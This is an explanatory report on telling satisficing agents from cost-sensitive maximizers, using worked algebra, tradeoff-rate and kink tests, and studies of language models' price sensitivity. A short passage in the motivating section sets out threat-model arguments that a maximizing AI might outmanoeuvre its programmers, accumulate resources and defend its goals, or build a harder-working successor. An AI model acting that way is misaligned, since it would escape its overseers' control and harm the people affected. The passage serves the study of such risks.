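# Telling Satisficers from Cost-Sensitive Maximizers: Why a Finite Cost-for-Success Tradeoff Rate Is Not Enough

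## Satisficers, maximizers and the price of success

A satisficer looks for an option that meets a set standard, whereas a maximizer picks the option it ranks highest. When improvements cost nothing, the satisficer stops at "good enough" while the maximizer carries on. When improvements are costly, a maximizer that counts costs also stops, because it turns down any improvement that costs more than it is worth. An observer who sees only that refusal may mistake the maximizer for a satisficer.

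### Simon's rule and the aspiration level

The idea comes from Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist. He was arguing against the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his alternatives, ranks them consistently and can compute which one is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described a simpler chooser, such as a person selling a house. The owner considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or reject each before he sees the next. He takes the first that reaches $15,000. The $15,000 is his aspiration level, the standard an option must meet.

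Simon anticipated the objection that any sensible seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. One of his replies was that the seller may never face that choice, because the alternative to accepting $16,000 is to wait for a better offer that may not come. Another was that a two-valued scale, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, can approximate a finer scale on which each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. If so, sellers using either scale will often make the same decisions, which is why they are hard to tell apart.

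In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) gave the definition in its plainest form. The decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative he should find, and as soon as he discovers one that meets it, he ends the search and chooses it. Aspirations also move. They rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, condense the procedure into three steps:

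1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an alternative meets or exceeds it, and take that one.
3. If none turns up within a fixed period, adjust the level and search again.

The procedure appealed to Simon because it demands little. His seller does not need to forecast future offers or estimate the cost of waiting longer. Simon granted that an agent could rank its options by a weighted sum of the pay-off and the cost of finding alternatives if it could measure both on one scale. One could then speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But he thought real choosers seldom know enough to do this. An agent that does know enough, and ranks its options this way, is a cost-sensitive maximizer.

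### Putting a price on success

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer gives each possible outcome a number for its value, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the products. It does this for every option and picks the option with the highest total. The cost-sensitive version subtracts one more term:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · v(s) − c(a)

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a possible outcome of that option, *v(s)* is the value of the success in that outcome, and *c(a)* is the disvalue of what the option costs, in the same units. The cost may be money, computing time, effort or anything else the agent would rather keep. Including the cost term does not make the agent a satisficer. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard classify procedures that add computational costs to a utility function as a form of constrained optimization, since they still yield an optimal solution under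 a modified criterion.

Suppose the agent already has a result at success level *x* at no cost, and it can get a better result at level *y* for some additional cost. The maximizer accepts if *v(y) − v(x)* exceeds that cost. This difference is its willingness to pay, the highest cost it will accept for the improvement. Dividing the difference by the points gained, *y − x*, gives the tradeoff rate, the cost it accepts per extra point of success. An agent that will accept a cost of up to 5 units to move from level 90 to level 95 has a tradeoff rate of 1 unit per point over that range.

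Success levels run from 0 to 100 and can be either scores on a task or percentage chances of succeeding. If the level is a chance of all-or-nothing success, and success is worth *W* units, then a level of *p* is worth *pW*/100. Each extra percentage point adds *W*/100, so *v* is a straight line, and an expected-utility maximizer with costs subtracted in this way has the same tradeoff rate everywhere on the scale. If the level is a score, *v* need not be a straight line, and the agent may value the step from 50 to 51 far more than the step from 98 to 99.

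A satisficer's standard has the same ambiguity. In the draft of his paper for the RAND Corporation, Simon (1953) described several ways to set the standard. The agent may require every possible outcome of an option to reach some minimum, require only the expected pay-off to reach it, or require the probability of falling short to stay below a small limit. An aspiration level of 95 could therefore mean a score of 95 or a 95 percent chance of success, which tolerates a 5 percent risk of failure.

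In *Rationality within Reason*, David Schmidtz (1992) distinguished moderation, which concerns how much an agent wants, from satisficing, which concerns how it goes about getting it. A low willingness to pay therefore does not by itself identify a satisficer. Someone who will settle for nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty may stop on reaching that standard, so he can be a satisficer with immoderate wants. Someone else may optimize carefully and still end up with little because she is content with little. Schmidtz also described an optimizer "of a more subtle variety", who stops searching when she concludes that more searching would not be worth its cost. She may stop at the same point as a satisficer, but for a different reason and using different information. Low spending in a test is therefore more direct evidence of moderate wants or high costs than of satisficing.

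### Three agents with one name

Writers use "satisficer" for agents that behave quite differently when options differ in cost. One kind, like Simon's house seller, takes the first option that meets the standard. Another surveys the options that meet the standard and takes the least costly. *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, draws much the same distinction between an agent that does whatever gets the job done and then stops, and a very lazy agent, which hates to do any more work than necessary. The very lazy agent is a maximizer in one respect, since it reduces its effort as far as the job allows.

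The third usage sets a standard for cost as well as for success. Simon allowed for this in 1955. He proposed a separate minimum for each component of an option when the components have no common measure, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. An option is satisfactory only if it meets every minimum. Artinger and colleagues give the example of a house hunter with separate aspiration levels for price, floor size and location. This person never has to decide how much floor space a better location is worth.

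The table shows how much the three agents can differ. Each holds level 90 at no cost and has an aspiration level of 95. The agent with a standard for cost takes the first offer that reaches level 95 at a cost of at most 5 units.

| Kind of satisficer | Offered 96 for 4 units, then 95 for 2 | Offered only 97 for 7 units |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first option that meets the standard | Takes 96 for 4 | Takes 97 for 7 |
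| Takes the cheapest option that meets the standard | Takes 95 for 2 | Takes 97 for 7 |
| Requires enough success and a low enough cost | Takes 96 for 4 | Refuses and stays at 90 |

The right-hand column matters most for a test that uses prices. The first two agents would pay 7 units or 700 for a lone acceptable offer, because their rules don't limit what they spend to reach the standard. Only the agent with a standard for cost has a finite willingness to pay. A tester who sees an agent refuse an expensive improvement has therefore ruled out the purest satisficers, at least if the improvement would have brought the agent up to its standard.

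From here on, "satisficer" alone means, as at the start, an agent that looks for an option meeting a set standard and does not seek the best. In tests that offer a single improvement at a cost, the satisficer has standards for both success and cost. In tests that let an agent search through options one after another, the satisficer is Simon's, which takes the first acceptable option. An agent that looks for the lowest-cost acceptable option is always described in those words.

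Two other uses of "satisficing" can cause confusion. Some economists model it as maximizing a utility function that is 0 below the aspiration level and 1 at or above it. An agent built that way chooses whatever gives it the best chance of reaching the aspiration level. It counts as a maximizer in this report, though the model encourages the suspicion that every satisficer is really a maximizer. The other use depends on motive. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper critical of satisficing, distinguishes an instrumental satisficer, which stops early because the time and resources saved serve some larger optimum, from a genuine one, which would stop even if the savings had no further use. Schmidtz's shopper who grabs the first decent toothpaste is instrumental in this sense, because he has more important things to optimize. An argument that treats early stopping as a sign that an agent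 does not aim for the most it can get therefore applies only to genuine satisficers.

### The running example

All the tests that follow use the same example. An agent has a result at success level 90, which costs it nothing. It is then offered level 95 at a stated price, and it can pay or keep what it has. The price is in arbitrary units of cost, and the tester can vary it. Four agents receive this offer.

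- The **proportional maximizer** values every point of success at 1 unit of cost.
- The **curved maximizer** values extra points less and less. A point is worth 1.25 units to it at level 90, and the value falls smoothly by 0.1 per point, so that it stands at 0.75 at level 95 and is still 0.25 at level 100.
- The **capped maximizer** values each point at 1 unit up to level 95 and at nothing beyond.
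- The **threshold satisficer** takes an improvement only if it reaches 95 from below and costs at most 5 units. Otherwise it keeps what it has.

The proportional maximizer makes sense whether the success level is a chance of success or a score. If the level is a chance, this maximizer values success at 100 units. The curved and capped maximizers make sense only if the level is a score, because an expected-utility maximizer must value equal increases in the chance of one fixed success equally. The threshold satisficer can apply its standard to either a chance or a score.

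Each of the four agents has fixed preferences, understands the offer and makes no mistakes. A tester cannot assume all of this about a real person or machine, but the simplification is useful because an observation that cannot distinguish these agents under ideal conditions will not distinguish messier ones.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

Arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe often assume an agent that pursues every possible gain. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the dangerous behaviours they expect, such as outmanoeuvring programmers and acquiring power, are "in a sense, a problem of the AI trying too hard". A companion piece, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, argues that an AI may have many easily satisfied goals and still keep acquiring resources if it has one goal that is never satisfied,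 or one that it can never be certain of having achieved. An AI that wanted only for a particular car to be red could go on spending resources to become more certain that the car was red, and to build defences against anyone who might repaint it.

Against that background, an agent that declines to move from 90 to 95 because the cost is too high looks like counter-evidence, and some current AI agents do stop with much of their budget unspent. Researchers can also quantify such choices. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) introduces litmus tests, which place a language model in a stylized decision with conflicting objectives and express its choices as a score. A tradeoff rate between success and cost would be a similar score, and people might conclude from a modest rate that the model is a satisficer.

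Writers disagree about how much that conclusion matters. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…*, a LessWrong post, disputes the step from "maximizes a utility function" to "seizes every available resource". It gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves, plays at a superhuman level and never tries to hack its way out of the game. The example shows that maximizing does not strictly imply danger, since a maximizer with narrow enough goals can be harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the other hand, doubt that satisficing would keep anyone safe, because an agent that does not mind how the job gets done might build a harder-working machine to do it. Their worry is a prediction about systems more capable than people, and a pricing test on a present-day agent cannot check it. Knowing which kind of agent one has is still useful, because a satisficer and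 a cost-sensitive maximizer will behave differently when the price of success falls or its rewards grow.

Suppose an agent at level 90 has refused to accept some cost to reach level 95, and the tester knows the highest cost it would have accepted. What else would the tester have to observe to conclude that the agent was looking for a result that met a standard, rather than the best result after counting the cost?

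## Why one measured tradeoff rate fits both kinds of agent

Simple algebra shows where a cost-sensitive maximizer stops accepting more cost for more success, and why a satisficer can stop at exactly the same point. The result has exceptions that matter for testing.

### Where a maximizer stops paying

Suppose success is all-or-nothing and worth *V* units to the agent. The agent can raise its chance of success by Δp if it bears a cost *c*. Let *k(c)* stand for the disvalue of that cost, meaning how much the agent minds bearing it, in the same units as *V*. Paying adds VΔp to the agent's expected value and subtracts *k(c)*, so a maximizer pays as long as

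k(c) ≤ VΔp

When the two sides are equal the agent is indifferent, and the examples here assume that it then pays. If every unit of cost is equally bad, k(c) = λc, where λ is the disvalue of one unit. The condition becomes

c ≤ VΔp / λ

If V = 100, λ = 1 and the chance of success rises from 90 to 95 percent (Δp = 0.05), the limit on the cost the agent will accept is 100 × 0.05 / 1 = 5. At a cost of 4 the agent comes out 1 unit ahead, and at a cost of 6 it would end up 1 unit behind. The agent has no standard for a good enough chance of success. It would take a 100 percent chance if that were free, and it rejects the improvement at a cost of 6 only because the improvement is worth 5.

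The limit depends on the ratio of *V* to λ, so an agent with V = 1,000 and λ = 10 also stops at 5. A low limit may mean that the agent cares little about success, or that it cares a lot about success but strongly dislikes the cost. The ratio can take any positive value, so any limit the tester measures could belong to a maximizer. It could also belong to a satisficer whose standard for cost equals that limit.

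The argument doesn't require a constant λ. With k(c) = c²/5, each unit of cost adds more disvalue than the one before, and the limit for the same improvement is again 5. A limit exists whenever the disvalue of the cost eventually exceeds the value of the improvement. If the success level is a score rather than a chance of success, the difference in value between the two scores replaces VΔp, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

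### Exceptions

Suppose the disvalue of a cost c is k(c) = 3(1 − e^(−c/10)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 3. An agent with this disvalue will accept a cost of up to 10 × ln 3, or about 11, for a gain worth 2. It will accept any cost for a gain worth 5, because the disvalue never reaches 5. A tester who offered only small gains would find a finite limit and might wrongly expect one for large gains as well.

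The shape of *k(c)* in real agents has to be measured. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 language models choose between New York hotels that differed in price, review score and other features. Among the 21 models that clearly preferred lower prices, a straight line best fit the response to price for ten, a logarithmic curve for another ten, and the two tied for one. A logarithmic curve flattens without ever levelling off, so it still implies a limit on the cost an agent will accept for any gain, though the limit is very high for large gains. Some models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, hardly reacted to price below about $200 a night but avoided hotels that charged more. Two models ignored price altogether. Kireyev also calculated that 20 of the models would pay between $68 and $1,071 for one extra point of review score on a $250 room. One such figure is not enough to tell which shape a model's price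 response has.

A cost that the agent does not mind sets no limit either, since λ is then zero. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) came close to this case with a hotel-booking task in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They estimated that Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay HK$849 extra for access to the hotel club. When the prompt added that the user was on a business trip with all expenses paid by the company, the estimate rose to HK$92,562. No room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200, so the second figure is best read as a sign that price had almost stopped mattering. The prompt also mentioned that the company wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, which may have made the model value comfort more as well as mind the price less. When the prompt described a student travelling on a tight budget, the same model always picked the cheapest room.

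The remaining exception is the reverse case, in which an agent can have a finite limit without disliking the cost, because it has a fixed budget and other uses for it. Suppose an agent has 10 units of computing time, which are worthless to it once the work is over. It can use them to move from level 90 to level 95 here, or on a second task where each unit earns one equally valuable point, up to ten points. It will give up at most 5 units for the five points here. With a budget of 100 units, it could finish the second task and still have 90 left, so its limit for the same five points would rise to 95.

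Economists call the implied price of a scarce resource its shadow price. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives one for language models that must divide a fixed supply of tokens, the word fragments they generate, among many questions. The objective has no penalty for using tokens, but the best allocation still stops spending tokens on a question once the benefit of one more falls to a shadow price shared by all questions. It also abandons questions whose benefit would not justify the tokens at that price. As the budget grows, the price falls towards zero. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) converts a similar budget problem into maximizing accuracy minus λ times the computing cost, which is a cost-sensitive maximizer's formula. While the budget stays the same, an observer cannot tell from spending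 alone whether λ reflects a dislike of cost or a shortage of compute.

Some agents follow the budget more crudely. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports on agents that call outside tools to answer questions. When the experimenters doubled the budget, agents whose instructions drew attention to it answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They called a source that kept failing about twice as often, and their success rate did not improve. Their earlier stopping point was therefore evidence about the budget, not about how much weight they gave to saving calls.

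### Moderate effort as an optimum

The same reasoning applies when an agent chooses how hard to work, with no one quoting it a price. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, describe an agent that receives a share of the reward for a task and pays for its own effort. It chooses an amount of effort *x* to maximize

αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

Here α is the agent's share of the reward and *M* is a ceiling on success, which effort approaches but never reaches. The letters *k* and *c* have new meanings in this formula: *k* sets how quickly success approaches the ceiling, and *c* is the cost of one unit of effort. Another unit is worth its cost until the marginal benefit, αMk·e^(−kx), has fallen to *c*. Solving for *x* gives the best amount of effort:

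x* = (1/k) · ln(αMk / c)

With α = 1, M = 0.9, k = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the maximizer stops at about 7.6 units of effort, with success at 0.88, just below the ceiling of 0.9. Reaching 0.89 would take about 1.4 more units of effort, at a cost of 0.014 for a benefit of 0.01. An observer would see the agent stop at 88 percent when it could have done better. A satisficer that raised its effort gradually and had an aspiration level of 88 percent would stop at the same point.

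Doing nothing can also be optimal if αMk is no greater than *c*, because even the first unit of effort then costs more than it brings in. In this example, that happens when the agent's share of the reward falls to about 2 percent.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted curves of this kind to real language models. For Llama-3.2-3B on a set of mathematics problems, accuracy stayed at zero for the first 177 tokens and then rose toward a ceiling of 82 percent. The curve comes from data, but the researchers chose the costs per token themselves. At one of these costs, 0.02, an agent that kept the whole reward would do best to stop after roughly 800 tokens, with accuracy near 78 percent. When the researchers prompted a much stronger language model to pick a model and a token budget, its choice of model broadly matched the optimum, but its choice of budget did not. The formula shows that a maximizer would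 choose moderate effort, but it does not show whether any given language model chooses its effort in this way.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) presents a rule for deciding how many software tools to give a language model before it starts a task. The rule gives credit if the set contains the tools the task requires and subtracts λ times the set's total cost. On simulated retail customer-service tasks, it cut the number of information-reading tools from 7 to an average of 4.4 with about the same success. The designers trained the rule to maximize benefit minus cost, but it looks like satisficing because it stops once the tools are sufficient.

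### Four agents with the same switching price

For the running example, the table gives the highest price at which each agent accepts the step from level 90 to level 95.

| Agent | How it arrives at its limit | Highest price it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional maximizer | Five points at 1 unit each | 5 |
| Curved maximizer | Value per point falls evenly from 1.25 to 0.75, averaging 1 over five points | 5 |
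| Capped maximizer | Five points at 1 unit each, none of them above the cap | 5 |
| Threshold satisficer | Level 95 meets its standard for success, and 5 is its standard for cost | 5 |

For the curved maximizer, gaining *d* points above level 90 is worth 1.25*d* − 0.05*d*². A 5-point gain is therefore worth 6.25 − 1.25 = 5.

All four agents pay 4 and refuse 6. A tester could quote a hundred different prices for the same step and still get the same answers from all four. More repetitions would measure the switching price more precisely, but they wouldn't change the odds the tester gave each agent before the test. If the success level is a probability, only the proportional maximizer and the threshold satisficer remain, and they still give the same answers.

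All four agents therefore have a tradeoff rate of 1 unit per point. For the proportional maximizer, that is what each point is worth. For the curved maximizer, it is an average, and only the point in the middle of the range is worth exactly that much. The threshold satisficer does not value individual points, so its rate is just the highest cost it will accept to reach its standard, divided by how far below the standard it happened to be. The agents respond differently to other offers, such as a step that ends below 95 or starts there, but these differences can't be predicted from the single rate.

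Loose definitions of "satisficer" make the confusion worse. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2011) remarked that a satisficer content with a certain level of utility is simply a maximizer with a bounded utility function. In the comments, one reader preferred a two-valued utility function, much like the one some economists use, with a cost for resources added. Such an agent has a finite willingness to pay, so people who call it a satisficer will naturally take a finite rate as a sign of satisficing. In this report's terms, it is a cost-sensitive maximizer. Armstrong concluded that he and the reader agreed about how each kind of agent would behave and disagreed only about what to call a satisficer.

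### What a finite limit rules out

Finding the switching price rules out some kinds of agent. If the agent had ample resources and refused the improvement at a price of 6, it is not a maximizer that ignores that cost, since such an agent would have accepted at any price. The refusal also rules out satisficers that would accept any price to reach level 95, and maximizers whose disvalue for the cost levels off below the value of this improvement.

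These exclusions apply only to the cost that the tester varied. An agent that refuses to spend more than 5 units of money may still use unlimited computing time or accept any amount of inconvenience to other people. Someone worried that an agent would seize every available resource can therefore learn something from its refusal to pay, but only about one resource and one size of gain.

### Switching prices in language models

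*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) measured switching prices in six language models. Each model acted as a user's assistant and accepted or declined offers of money in return for discomfort to the user. The money is the agent's gain, and the user's discomfort is the cost. In each of four scenarios, the researchers fixed the amount of discomfort and varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, asking about every offer five times. They fitted a curve to the answers to find the payment at which the model would accept half the time. The table shows these payments in euros.

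| Model | Wait 60 minutes for an appointment | Walk 5 kilometres | Wait 60 more minutes for food | Electric shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | under 0.10 | over 1,000 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
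| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |

Most of the models had a fairly sharp boundary between offers they declined and offers they accepted, so a switching price does describe their behaviour. All six are now old, and newer models may choose differently, but the results would still be hard to interpret because both kinds of agent fit them. Llama accepted about €1 for any shock up to roughly two thirds of the maximum. A satisficer that required at least €1 and tolerated pain only up to that level would accept much the same offers. So would a maximizer that valued avoiding a shock at about €1 until the pain became severe, and at far more after that.

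The waiting scenario resembles the case of disvalue that levels off. Llama required €0.96 to wait one hour and about €1 to wait up to five hours, so the extra hours added almost nothing to the price. Gemini required just as little for long waits. Multiplying Llama's one-hour price by five would have predicted nearly €5 for a five-hour wait.

Some answers fit neither kind of agent in its simple form. Models sometimes turned down money that came with no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, they often replied that the offer was suspicious. If that explanation is accurate, they were counting a hidden cost that the experiment did not include. Asking the models to reason before answering removed this behaviour in DeepSeek and GPT-4o and reduced it in several others.

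The prices also changed with the prompt's wording and language. Mixtral's price for an hour's wait rose from €7.95 to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor, and to more than €1,000 when the prompt was in Dutch. Llama's price barely changed across the English versions but also rose above €1,000 in Chinese. A measured switching price therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and an unusually low or high price may reflect a phrase in the instructions rather than a lasting attitude to cost.

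### Allowing for satisficing in the estimate

Researchers who estimate willingness to pay usually assume that every respondent was maximizing. Sandorf and Campbell (2019) relaxed that assumption in *Accommodating satisficing behavior in stated choice experiments*. They used data from 343 people in the Republic of Ireland, who each made twelve choices between two trays of chicken fillets and buying neither. The trays differed in price, region of origin, food testing, traceability and animal health standards. In the usual analysis, every respondent weighs all the other features against the price. Sandorf and Campbell allowed for the possibility that some respondents took the first tray that met a fixed standard, such as Irish origin, and bought neither if both trays fell short. They checked 944 such rules against the answers.

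About 14 percent of respondents fitted at least one rule in all twelve choices, and 8 percent consistently took the first Irish tray. In the simplest model, allowing for these respondents lowered the extra amount that people would pay for Irish chicken from €2.50 to €1.96 a tray. A more flexible model, which divided the maximizers into two groups with different tastes, gave an average of €4.45 when it ignored satisficing and €2.15 when it allowed for it. For the five features that the researchers priced, ignoring satisficing made the averages 1.4 to 2.1 times as high. These averages are imprecise. The 95 percent interval around the €4.45 ran from €1.69 to €12.80, and the interval around the €2.15 was even wider.

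The revised figures describe only the respondents whom the model treats as maximizers. Sandorf and Campbell note that such a price can't be calculated for an individual satisficer, because she makes no trade-offs between features. For example, if someone always takes the first Irish tray, we can't tell from her choices how many euros Irish origin is worth to her.

She may not be a satisficer, since a maximizer with a very strong taste for Irish chicken could make the same choices. When Sandorf and Campbell ignored satisficing, their model put 19 percent of respondents in a group with an extreme preference for Irish chicken. When they allowed for it, that group shrank to 12 percent of the maximizers, probably because some of its members were now classed as satisficers. The count of satisficers also depends on the order in which people looked at the trays, which the researchers did not observe.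 They assumed that people read from left to right, and found that 14 percent fit a satisficing rule throughout. Assuming right to left instead lowered that share to 9 percent.

The share of respondents who fitted a rule depended even more on how many choices the researchers required the rule to explain. When they split the twelve choices into three blocks of four and let people change rules between blocks, 52 to 58 percent of respondents fitted at least one rule in any given block. Many of those matches may be accidental, because four choices are easy to fit when there are 944 rules.

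## Testing for a sudden change in the tradeoff rate

All four example agents have the same tradeoff rate between level 90 and level 95. The tester can learn more by measuring the rate at several places on the scale and looking for a kink, a sudden change in the rate at one success level. An agent that wants level 95 and no more should give up nothing for points above 95. If the agent has no target, its rate should stay constant or change gradually.

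### The procedure and the four agents

The test needs the agent's willingness to pay for many different steps:

1. Choose steps that lie below the suspected aspiration level, steps that cross it, and steps that lie above it. If no level is suspected, cover the whole scale in narrow steps.
2. For each step, give the agent the lower level for free, offer it the higher level at a range of prices, and record the highest price it accepts.
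3. Divide each price by the number of points gained, and plot the result against the position of the step.

The table gives the highest price that each example agent accepts for four steps.

| Agent | 90 to 92 | 90 to 95 | 95 to 99 | 90 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional maximizer | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Curved maximizer | 2.3 | 5 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Capped maximizer | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Threshold satisficer | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

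The step from 90 to 95 doesn't distinguish between any of the four agents. The steps from 95 to 99 and from 90 to 99 distinguish the proportional maximizer from the curved one, and both from the other two. But the capped maximizer and the threshold satisficer give identical answers on both steps, so a rate that drops to zero at 95 does not by itself show that an agent is a satisficer.

Only the step from 90 to 92 distinguishes the capped maximizer from the threshold satisficer. The capped maximizer accepts 2 units of cost because it values each point below 95, while the threshold satisficer accepts no cost because 92 is still below its standard. This step also separates the curved maximizer from the other maximizers, but only by 0.3 units, which noisy answers could easily hide.

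Raising the starting level from 90 to 94 makes the contrast sharper. For the step from 94 to 95, the proportional and capped maximizers accept a cost of 1, and the curved maximizer accepts 0.8. The threshold satisficer still accepts up to 5, so its maximum cost per point rises from 1 to 5.

A maximizer with a two-valued utility function, like the one some economists use to model satisficing, would match the threshold satisficer on all these offers. Its value itself jumps at 95, not just the rate. If the jump is worth 5 units, the agent would accept costs of 0, 5, 0 and 5 for the steps in the table, and 5 for the step from 94 to 95. When the level is a score, these costs can show that an agent has a target, but not whether it is satisficing or maximizing a value function with a jump.

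### Patterns that resemble a kink

Wide steps can make a smooth curve look kinked. The curved maximizer's rate averages 1 per point between 90 and 95 and 0.55 between 95 and 99, so it appears to fall sharply at 95 in a plot of only these two steps. With one-point steps, the tester would find a rate of 0.8 just below 95 and 0.7 just above, which fits a steady decline of 0.1 per point. The capped maximizer's rate drops from 1 to 0 at 95.

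Steps of equal length prevent a misleading drop in the tradeoff rate when each added unit of cost matters more to the agent than the last. Suppose an agent values every point at 1 unit and assigns cost c a disvalue of c²/5, as in the earlier example. It accepts a cost of up to 5 for five points, or 1 per point, but up to about 2.2 for a single point. A tester who used short steps below 95 and long ones above it would therefore see a drop in the rate that was unrelated to the target.

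A spending limit can also make a proportional maximizer look like a capped one. A proportional maximizer with only 5 units to spend pays 5 for the step from 90 to 99, just as the capped maximizer does. The step from 95 to 99 distinguishes them, because the proportional maximizer still pays 4 for it.

### Whether the level is a score or a probability

Alaoui and Penta (2022) point out in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* that the axioms of expected utility theory impose no particular shape on the utility function over outcomes. The function can be straight or curved, and it can have kinks and jumps. An agent that cares a great deal about the 95th point and not at all about the 96th can therefore still be an expected-utility maximizer.

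An expected-utility maximizer must trade cost for probability of success at a constant rate if the only possible outcomes are success and failure and it subtracts the cost in the same way whichever happens. If it values success at 100 units, it must accept a cost of up to 5 units to raise its chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, and the same to raise it from 90 to 95. Under these conditions, an agent whose rate changes suddenly at some probability is not maximizing expected utility.

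The condition about costs matters because without it the tradeoff rate can vary. Suppose each unit of cost causes 1 unit of disvalue after a success but 2 after a failure, perhaps because a failed agent has fewer resources left. The agent would then accept up to about 3.4 units of cost to raise its chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, and up to about 4.8 to raise it from 90 to 95 percent. The rate changes smoothly along the scale, so a sudden change at 95 percent would still be inconsistent with expected utility.

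The test also requires that success and failure be the only outcomes. If a buyer accepts only machines that are at least 95 percent reliable, a machine's chance of working is effectively a score. A maximizer that wants the sale then has good reason to pay to raise reliability from 94 to 95 percent, but not from 95 to 96.

### The certainty effect

People can violate expected utility without having a target, because they also treat certainty as special. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard demonstration. People first choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4,000, then between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so an expected-utility maximizer who takes the certain $3,000 must also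 take the 25 percent chance of $3,000. Many people instead take the certain $3,000 and then the 20 percent chance of $4,000.

One explanation is that people replace each probability *p* with a decision weight. Bakó and Neszveda (2024), in *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship*, give a common formula for the weight:

π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They cite an estimate of 0.61 for γ when people choose between gains. The next table applies that estimate to a success worth 100 units and compares the resulting prices with those of an expected-utility maximizer and the threshold satisficer.

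| Agent | 50 to 55% | 90 to 95% | 95 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximizer | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with human-like decision weights | 2.6 | 8.1 | 20.7 |
| Threshold satisficer | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Unequal prices rule out the expected-utility maximizer, but the agent with decision weights also pays unequal prices. That agent pays the most for the last five percentage points, where the threshold satisficer pays nothing. A tester can distinguish the two by including steps above the suspected target, which is possible only if that target is well below 100 percent.

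Economists disagree about how common the certainty effect is. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a survey in which 78 percent of 143 experiments were consistent with it. Under the paper's stricter test, which requires the more popular option to change between the two choices, 41 percent of the experiments showed the effect and 7 percent showed its reverse. But *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) found no systematic effect when 900 people put a value on each gamble instead of choosing between gambles. A newer study by McGranaghan and colleagues, with 2,102 people, suggests that the effect depends on how much the second choice scales down the probabilities. It was strongest when they were scaled down a lot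 and disappeared when the scaling was mild.

This dispute also applies to the kink test, because willingness to pay is a valuation. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that valuations can be biased when answers are noisy. A tester who finds a kink in the prices should therefore check it with a few direct choices between options on either side of the kink.

Language models may distort probabilities as well. *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that prospect theory, the account of human choice that decision weights come from, often predicted language models' risky decisions, though the wording of the scenario made a difference. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a risk task with coloured boxes, every language model tested distorted probabilities more than the human participants did. Both studies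 used models that are now old, but they give testers a reason to measure this distortion before attributing a kink in probability to satisficing.

### When the attitude to risk changes at the target

A target can also affect which risks an agent takes. Animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to find less food than they need, and reliable ones when they expect to find enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a learning rule that makes a similar switch. An agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it does not know in advance. To score an option, it subtracts the aspiration level from the option's average reward so far, then multiplies the difference by the share of past trials spent on that option. It picks the option with the highest score.

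*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives an example that uses the number of trials in place of the share, which leads to the same choices. The agent has tried one option seven times, with an average reward of 0.4, and another twice, with an average of 0.6. If the aspiration level is 0.7, both options fall short. The scores are 7 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −2.1 and 2 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.2, so the agent picks the less familiar option. If the aspiration level is 0.3, both options are good enough. The scores are then 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent picks the more familiar option despite its lower average. An agent that chose the higher average would take the second option both times.

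The tester can see the switch only by offering options both above and below the aspiration level. When Shinriki and colleagues set that level at the highest possible reward, the agent never settled on an option and its losses kept growing. If only the best option meets the aspiration level, satisficers and maximizers aim at the same option.

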